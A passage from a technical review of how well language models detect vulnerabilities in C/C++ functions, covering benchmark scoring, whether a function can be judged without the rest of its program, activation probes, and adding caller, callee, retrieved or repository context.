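The clearest examples come from the 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, tested on the same 1,000 pooled pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, one of the smallest, flagged both functions as vulnerable in 98.9% of pairs. Its net score was slightly below zero, but its F1 was 66.4%, higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. OpenHermes-2.5 labeled both functions safe in 95% of pairs and had an F1 of 6.4%. Neither model was useful as a detector, and the 60-point gap in F1 reflects only which answer each gave by default.

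For 37 of the 68 models, all of them open, the interval for the net score included zero, so their results are consistent with ignoring the patch. One other model scored clearly below zero. The remaining 30, including all seven API models, scored clearly above zero, with net scores from about 3 to 22 points.

The best open models matched the best commercial one. Qwen3.6-27B had a net score of 20.5, and a version modified not to refuse requests had 21.9, compared with 21.7 for Grok 4.3. Size was a poor guide to performance. Qwen3-4B reached 9.6 points, while Hermes 4.3, with 36 billion parameters, reached 2.7. Of the 15 open models above 5 points, 11 were versions of Qwen.

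### Whether the protocol lowers the scores

Low scores could also come from errors in extracting verdicts from the models' answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a simple program that searches for the verdict line. To check it, they used three language models to classify the verdict in each full answer. Scoring with these classifications changed the pair-correct rate by 0.1 points for the median model.

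For a few models the change was large. Ministral 3 8B sometimes put its verdict in bold type, and the program failed to recognise the bold verdicts for 14% of functions. A more tolerant program raised the model's pair-correct rate from 8.3% to 11.4%. The judges also made mistakes. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, often read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", which cut GPT-5.2's pair-correct rate from 11.1% to 6.4%.

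A limit on answer length can also lower a model's score, because the model may reach the limit before giving a verdict. PrimeVul's published set-up allows 1,024 tokens. At that limit GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers, whereas with 32,768 tokens it always gave one. On the 90 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran at both limits, its pair-correct rate rose from 6.7% to 8.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

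The choice of model and test set mattered more. On the same test set, the seven API models differed by 7 to 18 points in pair-correct rate, and each model's rate varied by 5 to 16 points across sets.

A more serious weakness is that the study uses a single prompt. The researchers acknowledge that wording affects results and that they did not measure by how much. The prompt also asks for the verdict before the justification, so a model that does no reasoning beforehand must give its verdict before writing any analysis, which may have lowered some models' scores.

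All the pairs are in C or C++, and most of the sets were public before the models came out, so some models may have been trained on them. Stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared, so its best scores are not an upper limit on what language models can do.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also did not measure how well human experts do on these pairs, and they accept that some pairs are impossible to decide from the function alone. An accuracy of 57% would look less poor if a skilled reviewer could reach only 70%. They doubt that missing information fully explains the low scores, because a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could usually tell which function in a pair was vulnerable.

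## Whether a function can be judged without the rest of the program

Risse and colleagues argue that function-level detection is the wrong task to set a model, because the text of a function almost never contains enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. Their argument has four steps:

1. The label records whether the function made its program vulnerable.
2. That depends on the rest of the program, such as the values that callers pass in and what the called functions guarantee about their results.
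3. The text of the function does not include this information.
4. The text therefore does not determine the label.

Suppose two programs contain the same function, but only one ever passes it a dangerous value. The correct label is "vulnerable" in that program and "not vulnerable" in the other. A model that reads only the function gets the same input both times, so if it gives the same answer, it is wrong about one of the programs.

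### A division by zero in TensorFlow Lite

Risse and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. The affected function splits an array into equal parts. The code below is invented and shows only the relevant lines.

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits)
{
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
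        return -1;
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The check is meant to reject arrays that do not divide evenly. But `%` divides to find a remainder, so when `num_splits` is 0, the check divides by zero and the program crashes.

The crash can never happen if every caller rejects zero first. But if one caller takes the number from a file an attacker can edit, the attacker can crash the program. A reader who has only this function can't tell which is the case.

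Other ways of finding bugs have the same problem. It causes many false alarms in static analysers that examine one function at a time, and a test that runs a function by itself can fail on an input the program never produces. To deal with this, researchers in both fields write down preconditions, which are rules that callers have to follow, such as "`num_splits` is greater than 0". The datasets for function-level detection don't include preconditions.

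### All 151 vulnerable functions depended on context

To find out how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues returned to the 300 functions from their audit of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, 151 of which they had judged truly vulnerable. The same two researchers considered whether a reader could detect each of the 151 vulnerabilities from the function alone, and concluded that none could be detected that way. They call these context-dependent vulnerabilities.

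| What the flaw depends on | Functions | Range across datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A called function | 73 (48%) | 43–52% | An overflow that depends on what a lookup function returns (CVE-2019-14816) |
| An argument | 64 (42%) | 40–47% | A crash if a caller passes a null pointer (CVE-2013-6800) |
| A macro or global variable | 9 (6%) | 2–10% | A buffer that may be too small under some build settings (CVE-2014-8158) |
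| A type declaration | 3 (2%) | 0–3% | An integer overflow that depends on the size of a data type (CVE-2013-0892) |
| The execution environment | 2 (1%) | 0–3% | A file that has to be present in a certain directory |

The split between the top two rows partly reflects how the researchers assigned blame. When a check in either the caller or the called function would have fixed a flaw, they blamed the called function, so the flaw counted as depending on arguments. If they had blamed the caller, it would have counted as depending on a called function. Both kinds are context-dependent, so the rule affects the two rows' shares more than the context-dependent total.

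The two researchers agreed on 98% of functions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. The kappa probably includes the functions they had already rejected as not vulnerable. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it would be close to zero if both readers answered "context-dependent" nearly every time. High agreement shows that they applied the same criterion consistently, but the criterion could still be wrong.

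They also took 30 functions labelled benign from each dataset and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each one would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. One of these was `HTTP_Clone`, a function from Varnish, which is a program that stores copies of web pages. In the invented program, the function crashes because of a null pointer. They did not try to determine whether the 90 functions were safe in their real programs.

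### How strict the criterion is

By this standard, the invented `read_name` is context-dependent too, since it would never overflow in a program whose callers always keep `len` below 32. Most reviewers would still ask for a bounds check. A careful enough caller can prevent almost any memory error in C, so very few flaws could count as context-independent under the standard that Risse and colleagues set.

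Researchers in static analysis distinguish manifest bugs, which a tool can report without assuming anything about the callers, from latent bugs, which occur only under certain conditions in the caller. A function that frees a block of memory and then always reads from it has a manifest bug. The overflow in `read_name` and the division by zero in TensorFlow Lite are latent.

The argument proves that no judgment about a latent bug, made from the function alone, can be right for every possible program. The text can still give information about the label, because a reviewer can use it to judge how likely a flaw is. Code that copies data using an unchecked length from a network packet is more likely to be flawed than code that returns a stored setting.

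A reader may already know about code outside the function. *VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-21982, where a function uses the result of `devm_kasprintf()` without checking whether it is null. The function's text does not show that the result can be null, and the small model Qwen3-4B consistently labelled such code safe. But an experienced kernel developer would probably know that `devm_kasprintf()`, a standard kernel function, can return null when memory runs out.

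A looser standard gives a lower estimate of how many functions need outside context. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the text of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its confirmed defect, and asked whether the text was enough for a correct verdict. The model classified 99 of them (71.7%) as needing evidence from elsewhere. In 60% of those cases the evidence was in a called function, and in 19% it was in checks made by callers.

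One example is `pj_scan_get_char` from PJSIP, a library for internet calls. The function reads the next character of a message without checking for the end of the buffer. Whether it can read past the end depends on a data structure defined elsewhere and on a caller that moves the reading position.

That leaves 28% of functions that could be judged from their text, whereas Risse and colleagues found none. The difference is too large to come from sampling, so it most likely comes from using different standards. However, the 28% is based on one model's judgments, and the model's input already described the defect, which may have made the flaw look more obvious than it would to someone searching for it.

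PrimeVul's preference for commits that change only one function does not solve the problem. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes fixes that look trivial inside the function but make sense only with knowledge of the surrounding code. Understanding one of them requires knowing how parts of the program that run at the same time affect each other.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, which Böhme later co-wrote, gives some evidence of how often the surrounding code removes an apparent danger. It introduces Creed, a prompt that has a model read one function, infer the developer's assumptions, and list the conditions under which they would fail. The researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions with recent CVEs and checked the first item on each list by hand.

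Of these 50 findings, 37 were real vulnerabilities. In ten others, the model correctly identified a dangerous condition, but a caller or a called function prevented it. In the remaining three, the model missed a safeguard inside the function itself. So when the model read the function correctly, the danger was real in 37 of 47 cases, or 79%. The proportion would be lower in ordinary code, because every function in this test had a known vulnerability.

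### What changes when the functions come in pairs

The vulnerable and patched versions of a function have essentially the same callers. Suppose the repair to `slice_size` adds a test that rejects zero. The patched version is then safe from this flaw whatever its callers do, while the old version is safe only if they never pass zero. Someone who saw both versions could pick the vulnerable one without knowing anything about the callers.

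Models see only one version at a time, but they could still flag a function if its text allows the flaw and clear it if the text rules the flaw out. This policy would classify the `slice_size` pair correctly, even though the label strictly depends on the callers.

But a careless caller can usually still break the patched version in some other way. The patched `read_name` checks the length, but it would still crash if a caller passed a null pointer as `packet`. A model that flags every function a careless caller could break would therefore flag both versions. It would also flag most benign functions, since Risse and colleagues found a dangerous context for 82 of 90. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 flagged about 88% of the functions in the pooled set, though nobody has tested this.

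Some of these flags on patched functions may be justified. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) reviewed 97 flags that their detector, Phoenix, raised on patched code and that were counted as false alarms. They judged that 17 of them (18%) pointed to real security concerns. They agree that security is not a property of the code alone, and argue that a function is secure or insecure only relative to a specification of how it should behave.

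Patches also tend to leave the dangerous operation unchanged. *SBVUL* (2026) marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions, such as an out-of-bounds `memcpy`. In 113 (56%), the patch changed none of the marked statements, and 58 of the patches only inserted code, typically a check. In most pairs, then, the vulnerable and patched versions contain the same risky operation, and a model has to determine whether the surrounding code makes it safe.

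While building this test, the researchers found only four pairs in which the function contained no exploitable statement, and they replaced those pairs. The faulty operation is therefore nearly always in the function's own code. But the researchers had the patch and the CVE record to guide them, so this does not show that a reader without them would find it.

### A probe on the model's activations

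Cichoń and Dmitruk tested more directly whether the function text contains usable information. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a function. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these averages, to separate vulnerable functions from patched ones.

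The probe was always tested on projects it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was how often it scored the vulnerable function higher than the patched version, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A second classifier, trained on word frequencies alone, served as a comparison.

| Pairs | Number | Probe, across 67 models | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
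| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 72–83% (median 78%) | 64% |
| Patch removed code | 125 | 41–64% (median 55%) | 45% |

The written verdicts of six of these models, all open and with up to 14 billion parameters, ranked the functions correctly in 50–57% of the 1,000 pairs, counting a pair with two identical verdicts as half right. The probe reached 81–82% on the same pairs and models. Asking for a one-word answer and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" did no better than chance.

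Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a lack of usable information in the text does not explain the low scores. That seems right, but the information may have little to do with security. Patches usually make a function longer, so always labeling the shorter function as vulnerable would beat the probe. The result on pairs of similar length is meant to rule out the possibility that the probe relies on length.

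The probe may still have learned a related shortcut, that a function with one more `if` statement and an early return is usually the patched one. A 60-character check makes a 2,000-character function only 3% longer, so many of the 564 pairs could still differ by an added check.

The 125 pairs where the patch removed code support the same conclusion. A probe that recognised flaws should work on these pairs too, but the median score was only 55%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. That score may still reflect some real signal, because the vulnerable function is the longer one in these pairs, and a probe that had only learned to treat shorter functions as vulnerable would score below 50%. The researchers did not train a probe only on pairs of similar length, or on the activations of an untrained network, either of which would help settle the question.

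The probe also has an easier task than the models, because it learned from labelled pairs and only has to rank two functions, while a model has to judge each one separately. *Reva* describes a probe that judges each function separately, trained on PrimeVul's training pairs. The probe built on GLM-5.3-Flash classified 60.0% of the functions in 435 test pairs correctly. The direct verdicts of the three models in the study were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the probes built on them.

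The probe in *Reva* normally receives some information about the rest of the project along with the function. With a different model, removing all of this information lowered validation accuracy by only 1.9 points, which is within sampling error, so most of the signal came from the function itself. But the study did not check the effect of length or added code, so the probe may have learned the same shortcut.

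### Nobody has measured how well people do

Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure human accuracy on their pairs. The label audits cannot substitute for that measurement, because their annotators were confirming a known flaw, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. Ding and colleagues gave their annotators the commit message, both versions of the function, the CVE record and any developer discussion they could find. Risse and colleagues also worked from the patch.

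A fair baseline would give security experts one function at a time, without the patch or the CVE record, and score them on the same four pair outcomes as the models. Without that baseline, nobody can say how far the models are below the achievable score. Suppose a reader could judge 28% of pairs from the text, the share implied by the estimate from Li and colleagues, and had to guess at random on the rest. That reader's accuracy would be 64%, not far above the 61% that Grok 4.3 reached on the pooled set. An expert whose guesses were better than chance would score higher.

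The closest human evidence comes from experiments on code review, in which developers check each other's changes. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an experiment in which several developers missed a common vulnerability that was easy to detect. A significant portion of the others found it after the researchers told them that the change contained one.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers made sure the visible code was enough to find both vulnerabilities in the change. If reviewers still miss flaws then, human accuracy on single functions could be well below 100% even when no context is missing. But the participants were ordinary developers reviewing a change, not security experts searching a function for flaws, so their results can't be used as a baseline for the benchmarks.

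### Other ways to set the task

Risse and colleagues discuss several alternatives to asking a model whether a single function is vulnerable. The smallest change would be to let the model abstain when the function alone is not enough to decide. But by their count, a model that abstained correctly would do so on all 151 vulnerable functions and therefore detect none of them.

Researchers could also test models on units of code other than functions. Single lines have less context. Whole files have more, but a warning that a file of several thousand lines is vulnerable gives a developer little to act on. Another option is a slice, the set of statements from across the program that affect one operation. A slice can include everything relevant, but someone has to pick the suspicious operation first, which is a large part of the detection problem.

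A third proposal is to keep the function as the unit but give the model the whole repository as context. Most of the datasets record the fixing commit, so researchers could reconstruct the surrounding code. Risse and colleagues warn that this would not be enough to repair the benchmarks, because a model that ignored the context could still score well through shortcuts such as word counts. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), by contrast, argues that tests without context have made models look worse than they are.

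Under their most ambitious proposal, the model would state the conditions under which the function is vulnerable, or write a program or test case that triggers the flaw, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Creed takes the first approach. Its findings for TensorFlow Lite's function might include "crashes if `num_splits` is 0", and a developer could then check whether any caller allows that.

The Creed study counts a finding as correct if it matches the root cause and conditions of the known vulnerability. By that measure, the model explained 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities from the function alone. It reported the known flaw only in the vulnerable version in 33 of the 50 pairs, in both versions in six, and in neither in 11. It never reported the flaw only in the patched version.

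These figures are not comparable with the pair-correct rates on PrimeVul, because a patched function passes this test even if the model reports other problems in it. The model produced 310 findings on the vulnerable functions, about eight for every known vulnerability it explained. The researchers had also discarded ten of the 60 functions they examined because the root cause was elsewhere in the program.

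## Whether giving models more context improves detection

If a function's text leaves out facts that decide its label, supplying those facts should raise a model's score. Some researchers have added the function's callees (the functions it calls), its callers (the functions that call it), type declarations and global variables. Others have retrieved notes on past vulnerabilities in similar code or given the model a whole repository to search.

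*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* makes the boldest claim for context, attributing near-chance scores to its absence. The paper tested 13 models, most of which had an accuracy of 50% to 55% when given only the function. In CORRECT, the paper's own test with added context, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%.

### A patched function that still looks dangerous

Their main example is CVE-2017-7875, an out-of-bounds write. The code below is a shortened version with renamed variables.

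```c
static unsigned short total = 0;

total += strlen(chunk);
text = erealloc(text, total + 1);
strcat(text, chunk);
```

Each call adds a chunk of up to 12 characters to a growing text. An `unsigned short` usually holds numbers up to 65,535, so a longer text makes `total` wrap around to a small number. `erealloc` then allocates a block that is far too small, and `strcat` writes past the end of it. The patch changes the type of `total` to `size_t`, which can hold any realistic length.

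GPT-4o flagged the patched function when given only that function. The stated reason was that `erealloc` might return a null pointer on failure, as the standard `realloc` does. In this program, however, `erealloc` calls `eprintf` on failure, which prints an error and ends the program. A reader has to follow both calls to see that the danger GPT-4o described cannot occur.

The extra code helps by ruling out a problem other than the overflow in the patched version. This matters in a test on pairs, where many models lose most of their points by flagging both functions. The extra code does not help find the overflow, which is visible from the type of `total` and the addition.

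Even with callee code, GPT-4o missed the documented flaw in this example. When it was given the vulnerable version together with `erealloc` and `eprintf`, it correctly flagged the code as vulnerable, but only because an earlier loop reads 12 bytes of input without checking that there are 12. Whether that loop is safe depends on the callers, whose code CORRECT does not supply.

### How much CORRECT gives away

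CORRECT contains 2,000 pairs from 364 projects. Each pair comes with callees down to two levels, macros, type declarations and global variables. The functions average 1,574 tokens, and the added context averages 13,249. The 13 models were tested on 400 of the pairs.

The researchers used their knowledge of each vulnerability to choose this context, starting from the vulnerable statements and keeping only the code connected to them. They marked the statements on that path with the comment `//potential`, told the model to focus on those statements and the related parameters, and included the true CWE in the prompt.

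A detector in real use has none of these hints. If `read_name` were in CORRECT, the prompt would mention out-of-bounds writes and a comment would mark the `memcpy` line. The model would only have to decide whether anything stopped `len` from being too large. This is much easier than finding a flaw nobody has pointed out, though the hints are a legitimate choice because the researchers present CORRECT as a way to evaluate reasoning, not as a detection tool.

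CORRECT also changes the scoring. A flag on the vulnerable function counts only if the model names the documented flaw in its explanation. A flag on the patched function counts as a false alarm only if the model repeats that flaw or objects to the patch. The 67% comes from the stricter of two scoring modes. In that mode, a model that raises some other problem in the patched function has to set it aside and answer again, up to four times. If the model never mentions the documented flaw, its answer counts as correct.

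Under these rules, a model can flag every patched function for unrelated reasons without losing a point. The rise from about 50–55% to 67% therefore combines the effects of added code, hints and more lenient scoring of patched functions, so it does not measure how much the code alone contributed.

A model that named the documented flaw equally often in the vulnerable and patched versions would still score no higher than 50%, because its gains on the vulnerable functions would equal its losses on the patched ones. DeepSeek-R1's 67% is therefore evidence that its analysis depended on the patch.

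The published figures can also be used to roughly reconstruct the four pair outcomes. An accuracy of 67% means the pair-correct rate is 34 points higher than the reversed rate, so with a pair-correct rate of 37%, the reversed rate is about 3%.

| Outcome for DeepSeek-R1 | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Pair-correct | 37% |
| Both-flagged | about 10% |
| Reversed | about 3% |
| Both-cleared | about 50% |

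In about half the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 failed to name the flaw in the vulnerable function, although the prompt listed the right CWE and comments marked the relevant lines. Some of those flaws may depend on callers or on code more than two calls away, but in the other cases the model had the context it needed.

False alarms had a similar cause. The researchers read 37 patched functions on which DeepSeek-R1 and an older model, DeepSeek-V3, disagreed. In eight of them, the model that raised the false alarm had overlooked the repair. In one of these, DeepSeek-V3 reported that the code never checked for zero packets, although the patch had added that check. In the other 29, the model discussed the repair but wrongly judged it insufficient.

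Results also varied by type of flaw. The highest F1 any model reached was about 70% for mishandled resources, such as out-of-bounds accesses, and for incorrect calculations, but 60.5% for access control. A plausible reason is that the code of called functions can show how large a buffer is but seldom shows which users should have access to something.

### Pasting in every caller or callee

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four inexpensive models on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python, without hints about where to look. The vulnerabilities came from ReposVul, a dataset of fixes linked to CVE records. Each model was tested on the function alone, then with its callees, then with its callers.

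A vulnerability in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, shows why a model might need to see a function's callers. In CVE-2016-10129, the function `git_pkt_parse_line` responds to an empty packet by setting its output to a null pointer and reporting success. This is a vulnerability because one caller uses the pointer without checking whether it is null. If every caller checked, the null pointer could be a harmless way to signal an empty packet.

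The researchers could not extract any callers or callees for some functions. The table compares each model's results on the same functions with and without the extra code.

| Model | Alone → with callees | Functions | Alone → with callers | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 237 | 96.8% → 97.7% | 221 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 157 | 99.3% → 96.4% | 140 |
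| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 222 | 87.8% → 77.0% | 213 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 237 | 70.6% → 69.2% | 221 |

Of these changes, only GPT-4.1 Mini's drop with callees and GPT-5 Mini's drop with callers were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lira and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 75.6% to 51.0% in C when it had callee code. The first figure covers 356 functions and the second only the 204 that had callees available, so the 20-point drop in the table is the better estimate.

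The percentages are far higher than the scores on PrimeVul, but every function in this test was vulnerable. The study's "accuracy" is therefore recall, and a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 97.6% of the functions when given each one alone, but the test doesn't show how many safe functions it would also have flagged.

This also makes the drops hard to interpret. Adding callee code led GPT-4.1 Mini to flag fewer functions, which could only lower its score in this study. On patched functions, flagging less often might have removed false alarms, as knowing about `erealloc` should. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. Without that measurement, the study can't establish whether context improved or worsened detection.

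One of the researchers rated 986 explanations that the models wrote from the function alone, which offers some protection against a model that flags everything. The researcher found 928 of them (94%) correct about the type, location and cause of the flaw. This seems to conflict with the claim that no function can be judged alone. However, the rater may have been generous. GPT-4.1 Mini received full marks for correctness on 229 of 251 functions (91%), yet in the whole study it flagged only 76% of functions given alone. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these public vulnerabilities.

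The extra code roughly doubled the average C prompt, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers.

### Filtering the context first

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* tests added context on a balanced set of vulnerable and benign functions, so false alarms affect the scores. One example is a MariaDB function whose entire body was `return true;`. The patch made it check whether an expression used any tables. The original line looks harmless unless the reader knows that the database's query optimiser relied on the return value and could treat a changing value as constant, which caused a crash (CVE-2021-46666).

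The researchers first appended raw callers, callees and global variables to the input of two fine-tuned classifiers, CodeBERT and UniXcoder. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, with UniXcoder's dropping from 56.65% to 54.22% on PrimeVul. Both models accepted only 1,024 tokens, including the function itself, so long functions left little room for context.

Their own system, CPRVul, selects and shortens the context before a larger model reads it. For each function, it works as follows:

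1. A program analysis tool extracts the callers, callees and global variables from the repository.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each one. For a caller, the profile records where its data come from and whether it has checked them. For a callee, it might note that the function copies memory without a bounds check.
3. GPT-4.1 scores how relevant each profile is to the function under test, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit.
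4. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder reads the function and the selected profiles, writes an analysis and gives a verdict.

During testing, CPRVul has no access to the patch, the CVE record or the true CWE, so its selection is a fairer test of context than CORRECT's. For the training functions, however, GPT-4.1 used the patches and vulnerability records to write example analyses for Qwen2.5-Coder to learn from.

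The 32-billion-parameter version of CPRVul reached an accuracy of 67.78% on PrimeVul, compared with 56.65% for UniXcoder, which was given only the function. The two systems also differ in size and training, so the researchers removed one part of CPRVul at a time.

| Version of CPRVul | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.78% | 73.76% | 64.94% |
| Without profiling and selection | 65.42% | 72.20% | 62.52% |
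| Without training on written analyses | 52.54% | 52.38% | 52.41% |

Profiling and selection improved results on all three datasets, but only by 1.6 to 2.4 points, whereas training on written analyses added 12.5 to 21.4. Adding the filtered context alone lowered the accuracy of CodeBERT and UniXcoder in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.5 points.

CPRVul's largest gain over UniXcoder on PrimeVul was on permission and access control flaws, where accuracy rose from 52.08% to 79.17%. The researchers suggest that context helps because programs often check permissions in a caller. This explanation is reasonable, but the category had only 48 test functions, and the two systems again differ in model and training as well as context. On double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, CPRVul did worse than UniXcoder on TitanVul. A model can't determine the order in which functions run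 just from seeing which ones release memory.

The filter also adds a new source of error. GPT-4.1 has to recognise that a caller is relevant before the detector can use it, and if a profile doesn't mention that a check is missing, the detector would not see that evidence. The study included only functions of up to 1,024 tokens, so its results don't cover longer functions, where selection is probably hardest.

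### Retrieving knowledge of past vulnerabilities

Developers often repeat each other's mistakes, so a description of an old flaw might help a model recognise a new one. Systems based on this idea use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for entries related to the input and adds them to the prompt. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) counted 31 studies that apply this technique to vulnerability detection.

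Vul-RAG may be the best known of these systems. Its knowledge base comes from pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. For each pair, a language model recorded what the function does, what caused the vulnerability and how the patch fixed it. An entry for `read_name` might give the cause as "copies packet data without comparing its length with the buffer size" and the fix as "rejects lengths that do not fit".

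To judge a new function, Vul-RAG first has a model summarise the function's purpose and behaviour. It then searches with both summaries and the code itself, ranks entries by the words they share with each query, and merges the three lists. The model checks the retrieved entries one at a time, looking for one whose cause is present in the function and whose fix is absent. This suits a test on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, because the patched function should contain the fix.

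Vul-RAG's original evaluation used PairVul, a set of pairs from Linux kernel fixes in ten CWE categories. Kaniewski and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and matched the published pair-correct rate of 26%. Recall and precision were both about 59%, which implies about 59% accuracy, so the verdicts did depend on the patch. But Vul-RAG keeps a separate knowledge base for each of PairVul's categories, so the search in effect starts from the right type of flaw. This hint is much like the true CWE in CORRECT's prompts.

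VulInstruct retrieves rules for safe behaviour, called security specifications. A model derived one of these rules from a patch to libgadu, a messaging library that had accepted a server's security certificate without checking that it belonged to that server (CVE-2013-4488). The rule is that certificate checks must include the server's name. VulInstruct later retrieved it for a function in the web filter e2guardian and found the same omission (CVE-2021-44273). The missing check is easy to overlook because the connection otherwise works normally.

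VulInstruct gets its rules in two ways. It derived general rules in advance from 1,338 pairs in the CORRECT dataset, all public before the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul's test set. During detection, it also searches 173,070 CVE records for earlier flaws in the same project or in similar software, such as other image parsers, and works out which expectation attackers repeatedly exploited. A model scores every retrieved item from 1 to 10, and VulInstruct discards anything below 6.

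On PrimeVul, *VulInstruct* reports an F1 of 45.0%, a recall of 37.7% and a pair-correct rate of 17.2%, compared with about 13% for the best competing system. It uses CORRECT's scoring, so these figures are not comparable with ordinary PrimeVul scores. On a balanced test, this F1 and recall imply false alarms on about 30% of the patched functions and an accuracy of about 54%. VulInstruct improves on its competitors, but it is still weak at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

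### A common test of retrieval systems

Each of these systems used its own choice of models, data and measures, so Kaniewski and colleagues set out to compare them directly. Only 12 of the 31 studies had published their code, and only six, not including VulInstruct's, had published enough to rerun the system.

Five of the six systems ran on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs with 22 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The sixth, LLM4Vuln, partly depended on GPT-4.1. The averages below cover only the five models that gave readable verdicts in every system.

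| System | What it retrieves | Average pair-correct rate | Rate with its best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | Causes and fixes of past flaws | 20% | 22% |
| VulTriage | CWE descriptions and example code | 12% | 21% |
| SVD-Bench | Similar labelled functions | 8% | 12% |
| Llama-VD | Similar labelled functions | 8% | 15% |
| GRACE | One similar labelled function | 3% | 17% |

Descriptions of causes and fixes did better than examples of similar code. This is to be expected on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, because both versions resemble the same examples. VulTriage's published rate was 34% with GPT-4o. The best open model reached 21% with VulTriage, and only five of the 22 models could follow its output format well enough to score at all.

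These rates are hard to interpret without the reversed rates. With its best model, Vul-RAG had an F1 of 55% and a pair-correct rate of 22%. A model that flagged 61% of all functions at random would have the same F1 and an expected pair-correct rate of 24%. Vul-RAG's lead over the other systems may therefore come partly from dividing its verdicts more evenly between vulnerable and safe. GRACE with Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, flagged nearly every function and got almost no pairs right.

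The scores were low partly because retrieval often returned the wrong type of flaw. On a sample of PairVul functions, Vul-RAG's first three results included an entry with the right CWE 66% of the time. On a PrimeVul sample, that fell to 43%, even when the researchers counted every entry in the right category, useful or not.

Adding entries to the knowledge base did not reliably help. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on PrimeVul, the pair-correct rate rose from 17% to 23% as the knowledge base grew from a quarter to three-quarters of its full size, then fell when the last quarter was added. Kaniewski and colleagues suggest that the additional entries may have displaced better ones. Chance could also explain differences this small.

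In the most informative experiment, the researchers removed the search problem almost entirely by building Vul-RAG's knowledge base from the test functions, so that it described the flaws and fixes being tested. The average pair-correct rate on PrimeVul rose to 51%. The comparison with the earlier 20% average is approximate because this knowledge base covered only PairVul's ten categories. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B improved from 22% to 66%, and the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 73%.

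Relevant knowledge can make a large difference, even for a fairly small model, but no such entry exists for a newly discovered kind of flaw. Even with a description of the answer available, the average model got only half the pairs right, and the smallest Llama model got 13%. As with CORRECT, many errors remained after the researchers had supplied nearly all the information a model could need.

### Letting the model search the repository

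A model that can search the repository can gather its own context. It can start at `log_peer`, follow the call to `copy_label`, and find the flaw there. It can then search for the callers of `log_peer` to find out who controls the text.

JitVul, a benchmark built from 879 CVEs, tests this approach with ReAct agents. At each step, the model writes down what it needs to know, calls a tool that returns code from the repository, reads the result and decides whether to continue. *VulInstruct* describes the method as recursive retrieval of callees. The agent can follow a chain of calls as far as seems useful, whereas CORRECT always stops at the second level.

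The agents are better mainly at telling vulnerable functions from benign ones. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o flagged nearly every function in JitVul, so it got about 1% of pairs right, while the best configurations got about 20% right.

But a lower flag rate alone could produce that gain. If GPT-4o, given more code, flagged 72% of functions whether or not they were patched, its expected pair-correct rate would also be 20%.

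Searching also requires the agent to identify a suspicious operation before it can choose which function to open, a difficulty that CORRECT's hints removed. In the MariaDB case, nothing would lead a model to read the query optimiser unless it first flags `return true;` as suspicious.

### Finding unknown vulnerabilities in whole projects

Models can score low on these benchmarks and still find new vulnerabilities in real software. *VulInstruct* reports a high-severity flaw in production code that broke the same rule as an older CVE. The developers confirmed and patched it, and it is now CVE-2025-56538. A search of a whole project can move between files and concentrate on the code that looks most likely to be vulnerable, while a benchmark requires a verdict on every function. An agent with the right tools can also build the program and try to trigger a suspected fault, as Zhang and Chen's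 agent did when it checked dataset labels in 2026. This lets it discard many false alarms before a developer reads them. A search also counts as a success if it finds one confirmed flaw, even if it misses many others, and the number missed can't be known for code with unknown vulnerabilities.

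## Whether reasoning improves detection

Giving a model more code doesn't help if the model misreads it. DeepSeek-R1 missed about half the flaws in CORRECT even when the relevant lines were marked. Researchers have therefore also tried to improve how models analyze code. The simplest methods ask a model to justify its findings or let it reason for longer. Others train the model on analyses of vulnerabilities or have several copies of it check one another's work.

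### Asking for a justification
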